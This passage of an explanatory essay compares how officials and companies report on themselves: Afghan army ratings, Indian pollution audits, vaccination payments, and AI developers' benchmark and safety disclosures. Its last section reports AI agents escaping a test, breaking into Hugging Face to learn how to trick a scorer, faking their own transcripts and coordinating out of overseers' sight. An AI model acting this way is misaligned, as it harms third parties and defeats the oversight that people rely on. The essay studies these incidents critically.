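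The director of SIGAR's lessons-learned programme, a former State Department contractor, suggested that officials often restrict documents to avoid trouble if something gets out, which he did not think was necessarily sinister. This can still leave the public with an overly favourable picture, because officials are more likely to get into trouble for releasing bad news than good news.

### The Afghanistan Papers and the commanders' replies

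In December 2019 the *Washington Post* published the "Afghanistan Papers", a collection of interviews it had obtained through a lawsuit. SIGAR had conducted the interviews for its lessons-learned reports, and the *Post* presented them as proof that officials had misled the public. Military Times quotes Bob Crowley, a former military adviser on counter-insurgency, as saying in 2016 that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible". It also quotes Douglas Lute, who had coordinated the war from the White House, as saying of American officials in 2015, "We didn't have the foggiest notion of what we were undertaking."

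Crowley described manipulation, while Lute described ignorance, which can produce sincere optimism. Crowley cannot have been literally right about every figure, because the Defense Department reported in 2011 that no Afghan battalion was independent. Both men were looking back, in interviews meant to find out what had gone wrong, but they spoke years before the Afghan government fell, so its collapse did not influence their answers.

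Public statements sometimes went further than the ratings. In 2012 the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, spoke of a turning point at which officials saw "the Afghan army able to do its job". No more than a fifth of the assessed army units reached the top level in any rating period that year, and even those units were rated on the assumption that they had foreign advisers. Panetta was describing a trend, and the army's ratings were rising, so his statement was generous to the evidence but not plainly false.

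General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force in 2009 and 2010, rejected the charge of dishonesty in an interview with Military Times in September 2021. He said critics assumed officers were either stupid or dishonest, and that he "didn't see either of those". He said he had seen people who were trying to complete narrow tasks and did not always feel that wider problems were theirs to report. He added that a leader who wants troops to capture a hill cannot tell them the odds are about even.

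McChrystal's example explains why a commander sounds confident in front of his soldiers. It is less convincing as a defence of optimism before Congress, which needs to know the odds to decide whether to keep fighting. If the concern is that soldiers also hear what their general says in public, he can give legislators his estimate in a closed session.

General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after Kabul fell that neither he nor anyone else had seen signs that the army and government would collapse in 11 days. His statement is compatible with years of warnings about the army's weakness, because those warnings gave no date.

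Many of those warnings were public. In June 2010, PBS's *Rating System of Afghan Forces 'Not Reliable'* reported SIGAR's first audit of the grades. SIGAR reported in 2017 that after more than $70 billion in American spending, the Afghan forces were "not yet capable of securing their own nation". On 29 July 2021, about two weeks before the government fell, Sopko told reporters that nobody who had read his office's reports should be surprised by the army's problems.

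The Defense Department did not keep Congress and the public entirely uninformed. Livieratos argues that civilians continued to support the military's approach because generals commanded more respect than SIGAR. He cites Congressman Marty Meehan, who told a 2006 hearing that he was increasingly pessimistic about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but still voted for the money the military requested. Optimistic reporting probably made such votes easier to defend, but it cannot fully explain them if legislators who doubted the reports voted the same way.

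### The records still to come

SIGAR closed on 31 January 2026, as Congress had required. Its final report, published in December 2025, identified 1,911 weaknesses in how agencies had managed their programmes and listed poor information and unreliable data as one of six main types. The closure ended one of the Afghanistan War Commission's requests for information.

Chaudhary and Jackson (2026) announced on 27 August, in *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission*, that congressional leaders had extended the commission's deadline by a year, to August 2027. The Afghanistan War Commission (2026) had received about 64,000 pages of government documents that year, roughly a third of all it had obtained. The new pages include White House papers from all four wartime administrations and regular reports to President Obama from the secretary of state and the special representative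 for Afghanistan and Pakistan. Researchers could compare these with what officials told the public at the time.

As of August 2026, the commission was still waiting for important papers on Obama's decision to send more troops and for written advice from the generals who oversaw the withdrawal. The executive branch must also clear the commission's report before publication. The State and Defense departments and the CIA will take part in that review, so some of the agencies whose assessments the commission is examining will help decide which of their records the public can read.

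## Pollution, vaccination and audit reports tested against independent measurement

Civil administration provides better evidence than the Afghan war of how incentives affect official reports. The war has no control group of advisers who gained nothing from a good rating, to show how much such gains affected the ratings. In civil administration, governments, donors and researchers have sometimes changed who pays for a report or who can check it, and researchers could then compare the reports with independent measurements.

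### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits on about three days, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The court that created the system tried to limit this conflict of interest by barring auditors from working for one factory more than three years in a row and threatening to decertify dishonest ones. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories reported paying an average of 24,000 (about $480) for an audit, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

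For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test different auditing rules. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for the new system, which ran for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

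Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect these checks. This table, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates, shows how many readings were within the legal limit.

| Rules | Within the limit, auditors' readings | Within the limit, repeated readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
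| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 81%.

Carelessness cannot explain the pattern of these errors. Under the old rules, 73% of auditors' readings for particles in chimney gas were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the repeated readings were in that range. If factories had adjusted their emissions to stay just within the limit, the repeated readings would have clustered there too.

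Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their cleaning equipment that day and polluted more by the time the engineers arrived. Some of the difference under the old rules may reflect real changes in pollution. But factories under the new rules also knew their audit dates and had more to fear from an honest auditor, so cleaning up for the audit cannot easily explain why the difference shrank.

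Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who appointed and paid the auditor. They thought some of the changes would be weak alone. An auditor who received higher fees without checks could simply keep the money, and one who still needed factories to rehire him would gain from a reputation for leniency even if someone checked his work. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once.

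Average pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. In the past, the regulator had threatened to close a plant or had cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

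### Payment for each child reported

Duflo and colleagues weakened an incentive to misreport, whereas Gavi, an international alliance that helps poor countries vaccinate children, created one. In 2000 it began offering governments a fixed payment for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). It counted these children using the governments' own records.

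Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official records with surveys that asked families directly. Their summary for the Center for Global Development, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, estimates that Gavi's offer led to a 5% overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries.

Records and surveys would disagree even if nobody gained from a high figure. In Sierra Leone, researchers checked records from 120 clinics against the vaccinations children had received and found that the existing register was correct for 79% of the children and a new one for 72% (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Strengthening State Capacity in Health with Administrative Data in Sierra Leone*). The timing of the gap is therefore better evidence of an incentive effect than the gap itself. McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, notes that over-reporting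 clearly increased after the payments began. A real improvement in vaccination would have raised the survey figures as well as the official ones.

Sandefur and Glassman found a similar pattern in schools. Before African governments abolished school fees, official enrolment figures differed from survey figures by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Afterwards, when schools depended on central grants for each pupil, the gap grew by about 10 points. Abolishing fees may well have brought more children into school, but the surveys would have counted them too. Sandefur and Glassman concluded that schools had misled their own governments about enrolment, whereas governments had misreported vaccinations to foreign donors. Head teachers had much the same incentive to inflate their registers as Afghan commanders who kept the salaries of ghost soldiers had to inflate their rolls.

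University of Washington researchers had earlier warned about Gavi's payments in a study of 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, described in the university's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). In the countries that took part in Gavi's scheme, official reports implied that nearly 14 million children had received the vaccine, but surveys implied 7.4 million, according to HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*. At $20 a child, Gavi had paid an estimated $290 million, when the surveys justified about $150 million.

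Gavi defended part of the record in its *Immunisation services support ISS update*, which said that 35 of the 51 countries in the scheme had official figures close to World Health Organization and UNICEF estimates, had figures within the study's margin of error, or had received no reward. Not all 35 necessarily reported accurately, because a country that received no reward may still have exaggerated. But Gavi also found three countries that would have earned more, about $1.5 million in all, if it had used the international estimates instead of their own records. Those governments had evidently not inflated their figures to get as much money as possible.

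Surveys are also an imperfect standard. Surveys listed in *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* put DTP3 coverage in Nigeria at 68% in 2010 and 45% in 2011. Vaccination cards confirmed almost the same share of children in both surveys, 25% and 26%. The remaining 43% and 18% depended on what families remembered, so the apparent drop in coverage came entirely from their recollections.

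People may also claim vaccinations they have not had. Collins (2024), in *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs*, compared surveys with official records in 14 countries and found that self-reported vaccination rates were typically much higher than recorded rates. If parents exaggerate in the same way, surveys of childhood vaccination will overstate coverage and hide some of the inflation in official figures.

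Official figures are also well above survey estimates for other vaccines, by about as much as for DTP3, which is a more serious difficulty for the claim that Gavi's money caused the inflation. Poor record-keeping or a general wish to report success must therefore explain part of the gap. The Center for Global Development has reported that over- and underestimates of vaccination used to roughly cancel out, but that countries, especially the poorest, have become increasingly over-optimistic in recent decades, a trend that random mistakes would not produce.

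The official figures exaggerated progress, but some of it was real. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys to avoid relying on inflated records, and estimated that DTP vaccination rates had risen by about 8 percentage points in countries eligible for Gavi's support. The uncertainty was wide, from about 2 to 14 points.

### Readings that officials cannot alter

Chinese local governments used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which set reduction targets and rewarded officials for meeting them, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). Automatic monitors later made the readings harder to manipulate. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the change. The reported concentration of PM10, particles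 small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

This method, called *regression discontinuity*, assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the same moment. Air quality can worsen over a season, but is unlikely to worsen suddenly on the day a city switches to automatic monitoring. Cities also switched on different days, so a single national event cannot explain the rise. Random errors in the old figures would not produce an average rise of 35% either.

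The main weakness of this comparison is that the measuring equipment changed on the same day. If automatic monitors detect more particles in the same air than the old method did, the figures would have risen even in cities with honest officials. Running both systems at the same sites would show whether the equipment caused the rise, and MACV ran its old and new hamlet ratings together in this way in 1970.

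In a working paper on the same research, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in cities that were poorer and more polluted. The link with pollution supports the case for manipulation, because officials in polluted cities had the most to hide. The link with poverty is harder to interpret, because poorer cities may have had worse equipment. Online searches for masks and air filters increased after monitoring was automated, which suggests that people would have protected themselves more if the earlier figures had been accurate.

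Satellite measurements of how brightly a country is lit at night give economists an indirect check on official growth figures, because night lights usually get brighter as an economy grows. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared changes in night lights with official growth in gross domestic product (GDP). It classified governments by Freedom House's political freedom scores, as the Manhattan Institute's *Satellites to Authoritarian Regimes* explains.

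Martinez found that autocracies report more economic growth than democracies for the same increase in lights, which suggested that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, a government with real growth of 4% would report 5.4%. As an illustration, suppose lights grow by 10% and democracies typically report growth of 3%, while autocracies report 4%. Either the autocracies are exaggerating or their economies really do grow more for the same increase in light.

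Autocracies and democracies differ in ways that could affect how much light their economies produce. Martinez tested whether the mix of industries, urbanisation or electricity use could explain the result and found that they could not, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). In an early draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he also ruled out differences in statistical capacity, which would be the obvious source of honest error.

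The draft gives a stronger reason to suspect manipulation. The gap between official growth and the growth implied by night-time lights was larger when growth was low, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid. A government that wants aid has some reason to look poor, but only while it qualifies. Differences in how economies use electricity should not explain why the gap was larger before elections.

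Dictatorships may still differ from other countries in some way that Martinez did not measure, since countries do not become dictatorships at random. His 35% figure is also an average, so it cannot show that any particular government exaggerated.

Democratic governments also have an incentive to report high growth. Chan found that support for the incumbent rose by about 0.5% after democracies overstated growth by about 1%. Martinez attributes the greater exaggeration in autocracies to weaker checks. He told VOA (2022) that in democracies journalists scrutinise the figures, opposition legislators ask about them, and citizens can often demand official information. Statisticians under a dictator may also face severe punishment. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* notes that the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937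 census because the results were unwelcome.

### What applies to an occupied country

These studies support the predictions that bias rises when people gain from what they report and falls when outsiders can check their reports. Both mechanisms operate in occupations. An adviser who graded the Afghan unit he was training had a conflict of interest like that of a Gujarat auditor. Headquarters could have randomly assigned assessors from outside the training command and sent other people, unannounced, to repeat some of their ratings.

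Such checks work best on things an outsider can count, such as the soldiers present in a battalion. Paying soldiers by name also needs a check by someone who gets no share of the money, as Gavi's program did.

Independent checks are harder to arrange when the people in charge would rather not know the results. Gujarat's regulator helped design the experiment, and China's central government wanted to know whether local officials had met its targets. But a government that has promised voters an early withdrawal may be less interested in learning that the local army is weak. The League of Nations wanted better information about Iraq, but Britain argued against letting it keep an observer there.

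Assessors can also lose their independence over time. Duflo and colleagues followed their system for only two years and warned that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The danger is probably greater in war, where assessors may live alongside the officers they check and depend on them for protection.

No instrument can measure whether people regard their government as legitimate. Engineers can check chimney gas against Gujarat's limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and two of them using the same equipment should get similar readings. Pierre Orts had no such standard when he asked in 1931 whether political morality in Iraq had progressed as fast as its institutions. A survey could have asked Kurds whether they trusted the government in Baghdad, but only those who felt safe could have answered honestly, and Iraqi police had arrested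 a Kurdish petitioner the month before.

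## What AI developers have reported about their own systems

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) do most of the testing of their models themselves, whereas factories in Gujarat had to hire outsiders to measure their pollution. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) test their new models, choose which results to publish and explain what those results mean.

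AI developers publish several kinds of document. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A *safety framework* states which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous and what it would do if a model acquired them. An incident report explains something that went wrong. Launch announcements are mainly for customers and give the model's scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test problems. Governments and safety researchers rely more on the system cards and safety frameworks.

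Outsiders can check some of what AI developers report, since anyone can run a released model on a public benchmark. But they usually cannot test an unreleased model, or a released one with its safeguards switched off, and they cannot watch how a company uses its models internally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, has to assume that the companies' official reports are truthful.

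An outside benchmark may not be fully independent either. In December 2024, OpenAI showed that its o3 model could solve just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems curated by the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose the funding until the day of the demonstration. This gave readers a reason to ask who had controlled the test, though it does not show that the score was wrong.

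Companies sometimes test a slightly different model from the one they release. OpenAI tested near-final versions of its o1 model for dangerous capabilities, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the later changes were too minor to matter, but conceded that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

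### Usefulness, danger and safety

Developers make claims about a model's usefulness, dangerous capabilities and safety, and whether they gain from overstating or understating depends on the claim. High scores for usefulness attract customers. A low score for a *dangerous capability*, such as helping an amateur make a chemical weapon, can spare the company the cost of stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Claims about *safety* concern whether the model's training and safeguards will prevent harm in practice, and the company gains by making that protection look reliable.

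A company may gain from reporting that its model is dangerous, because the same result can also show how capable the model is. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, is useful to a bank's security team but dangerous in the hands of a thief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reported that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It also advertised a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks.

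Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, showed why companies should report a model's dangerous capabilities separately from its safeguards. They tested four models, all now old, on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were harmless enough to get past safety filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o showed similar knowledge, both answering 70–75% correctly. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests, and o1 with less than 15%.

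At that time, OpenAI had reported o1's capabilities without safeguards and its behavior with them. Anthropic had reported capabilities without safeguards, and Google had reported only how its model behaved with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues had to use the milder questions because they had no access to versions without safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's AI research score

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used test results to argue that their models were not too dangerous to release. The companies tested, among other capabilities, whether their models could do AI research, since a model that did it well might speed up the development of more dangerous models. Google DeepMind had reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, allowing the model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the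 score allowing several attempts and got about 0.72.

A few extra attempts can make this much difference. If a model succeeded on 15% of attempts and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in eight would be

1 − 0.85<sup>8</sup> = 0.73.

This is only an illustration, because DeepMind's score need not be a simple success rate. The more relevant figure depends on how people would use the model. A researcher who can recognise a good answer can run the model eight times and keep the best result, so the single-attempt score understates how much it could help him. The extra attempts help much less if he cannot tell good answers from bad.

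The low score suited DeepMind because it made the model look less dangerous. But DeepMind did the recalculation itself, and a company determined to hide the capability would have left the first score alone.

Stein-Perlman gave other examples of companies getting less out of a model than outsiders could. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of a test of AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already obtained 0.51 on the same part from the model's predecessor. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admitted cherry-picking these cases, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison, so the cases don't establish how often such large underestimates happened.

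Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies did not explain how they got from their results to their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was still below its high-risk threshold and did not say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 had about 30 pages on whether the model behaved as intended. But as he pointed out in a discussion of his critique, Anthropic said its case for safety did not depend on those tests. It depended on the capability tests, whose interpretation he found unclear.

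Some of this has improved. In July 2026, a Future of Life Institute reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests of autonomous research, and the institute found that the leading companies now documented how they tried to draw out a model's full abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out the aim and the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The same day, the foundation that runs the benchmark published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

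The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

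| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% score is real, and ARC Prize obtained it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can use the features involved, so a prospective Astra buyer might reasonably care more about this score than the lower one. OpenAI also disclosed the harness in a footnote, saying that the settings better matched real-world use and did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

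OpenAI's results table put Astra's 99.9%, achieved with a non-standard harness, beside the 7.8% that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard one. This made Astra's gain look like 92.1 points. On the standard harness the gain was 54.9 points, still a very large improvement. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison. The table also gave 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although The Next Web reports that the model cleared every level with a harness built by the chip company Nvidia.

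ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but said it was not claiming that the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had used the 99.9% score to declare that the AGI era had arrived.

#### Scores that changed after publication

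In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed several other scores within hours. Astra's listed rate of *hallucination*, or making things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The listed mathematics score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%.

Some changes did not help Astra. OpenAI raised Sol's score on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement look smaller, and it raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical test. OpenAI said most tests have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model and the test settings often still change just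 before a launch.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores. OpenAI's announcement states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published score was 99.9%, which matches the result at high effort. OpenAI may simply have replaced one run with the best of the six runs. The change added only 1.3 points, but choosing the best run could add much more on a noisier test.

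Reuel and Hardy also complained that the system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% was noise. If the test had 500 items, the 95% margin of error around 4.2% would be about 1.8 points either way, so chance might explain much of the change. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and chance probably would not explain it.

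### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's statements.

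| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the message board; staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data |
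| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents also used four accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports |

OpenAI admitted responsibility the day after it found the evidence. In that first statement, which it described as preliminary, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was partly true, because an internal alert on 19 July had helped staff trace the attack. But by leaving out the warnings in May and June, OpenAI made its monitoring look better than it had been. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already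 done so.

OpenAI also said in July that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) repeated this explanation a week later. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found a different motive. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

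OpenAI's first explanation was probably an honest mistake, since stealing the answers would already have been embarrassing. The new explanation was more worrying in one respect, because the investigators found that agents had also tried to tamper with records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked outputs, although the fakes the investigators saw were easily noticed tests. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans rather than the scorer.

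The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack, whereas people had previously believed that one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

#### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. Three researchers spent a total of six days at its offices. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The researchers took no payment, and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it, according to a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and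 collaboration* (2026).

The investigators' agreement did not allow them to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI claimed in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This was the most reassuring claim for OpenAI's customers, and the investigators could not check it.

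Three people had too much material to read, so they used AI models similar to the ones that had carried out the attack to analyse most of it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An investigator who relies on such an analysis could understate what the agents did even if nobody at the company interfered.

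### More access for outsiders

On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a separate review of how OpenAI monitors its agents internally. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. The public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

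On 16 November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its unreleased models and safeguards. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo interviews, and it acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but these details come from OpenAI's and the assessors' own announcements.

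Apollo also won some protection for its six researchers, who will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose any refusal to confirm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to volunteer, but agreed that Altman had promised more.

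### Disclosures against interest

Companies have also published facts that made them look bad. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets. It disclosed that staff had decided in June not to act on a warning, and admitted that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, which may have encouraged the behaviour. Outsiders would have found all this very hard to discover.

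At the time of that report, OpenAI was delaying Astra's release while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios. When it launched Astra, it disclosed that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading that reasoning. In the same announcement, OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and did not mention the decline in the opening.

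OpenAI also reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. This was unflattering for a product already on sale, but OpenAI published it beside Astra's 0%, so the comparison also advertised Sol's replacement.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

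These admissions are more credible than boasts because neither company had an obvious reason to invent them. But they may not have been entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI discovered its part in it, so keeping quiet would have been risky. Once OpenAI had admitted its part, outsiders had reason to ask whether other companies' models had done the same, and Milgrom's argument implies that companies will disclose more when outsiders would treat silence as a bad sign.

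In May 2026, before the public pressure over that attack, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by fabricating results or covering their tracks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. The companies were also not subject to the kind of incident-reporting law that a congressman was demanding that summer. Because METR covered several companies together, each may have found it easier to take part without looking worse than its rivals.

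### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can change its promises as well as its measurements. Anthropic had pledged in earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in a rewrite that took effect in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

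One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. If every company is allowed to continue because its rivals are continuing, none of their frameworks will stop a dangerous model when the race is close.

Anthropic might reply that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. The rewrite was also public, so readers could compare the two versions, as they could with the renamed top grade for Afghan units in 2011. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause alone, the old pledge had become misleading, and dropping it made the policy more accurate. Only internal records from the time could show when the company stopped believing it would keep the promise.

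Even so, because of the change, a statement in Anthropic's later reports that it has complied with its policy gives less assurance than the same statement would have given in 2025. The rewrite also added some outside checks. The institute credits the current framework with reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and of whether the company follows its own procedures. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

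### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers many more companies than these episodes. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators. It relied mostly on public documents but also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

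| Company | Overall (4.3 is the maximum) | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | D |
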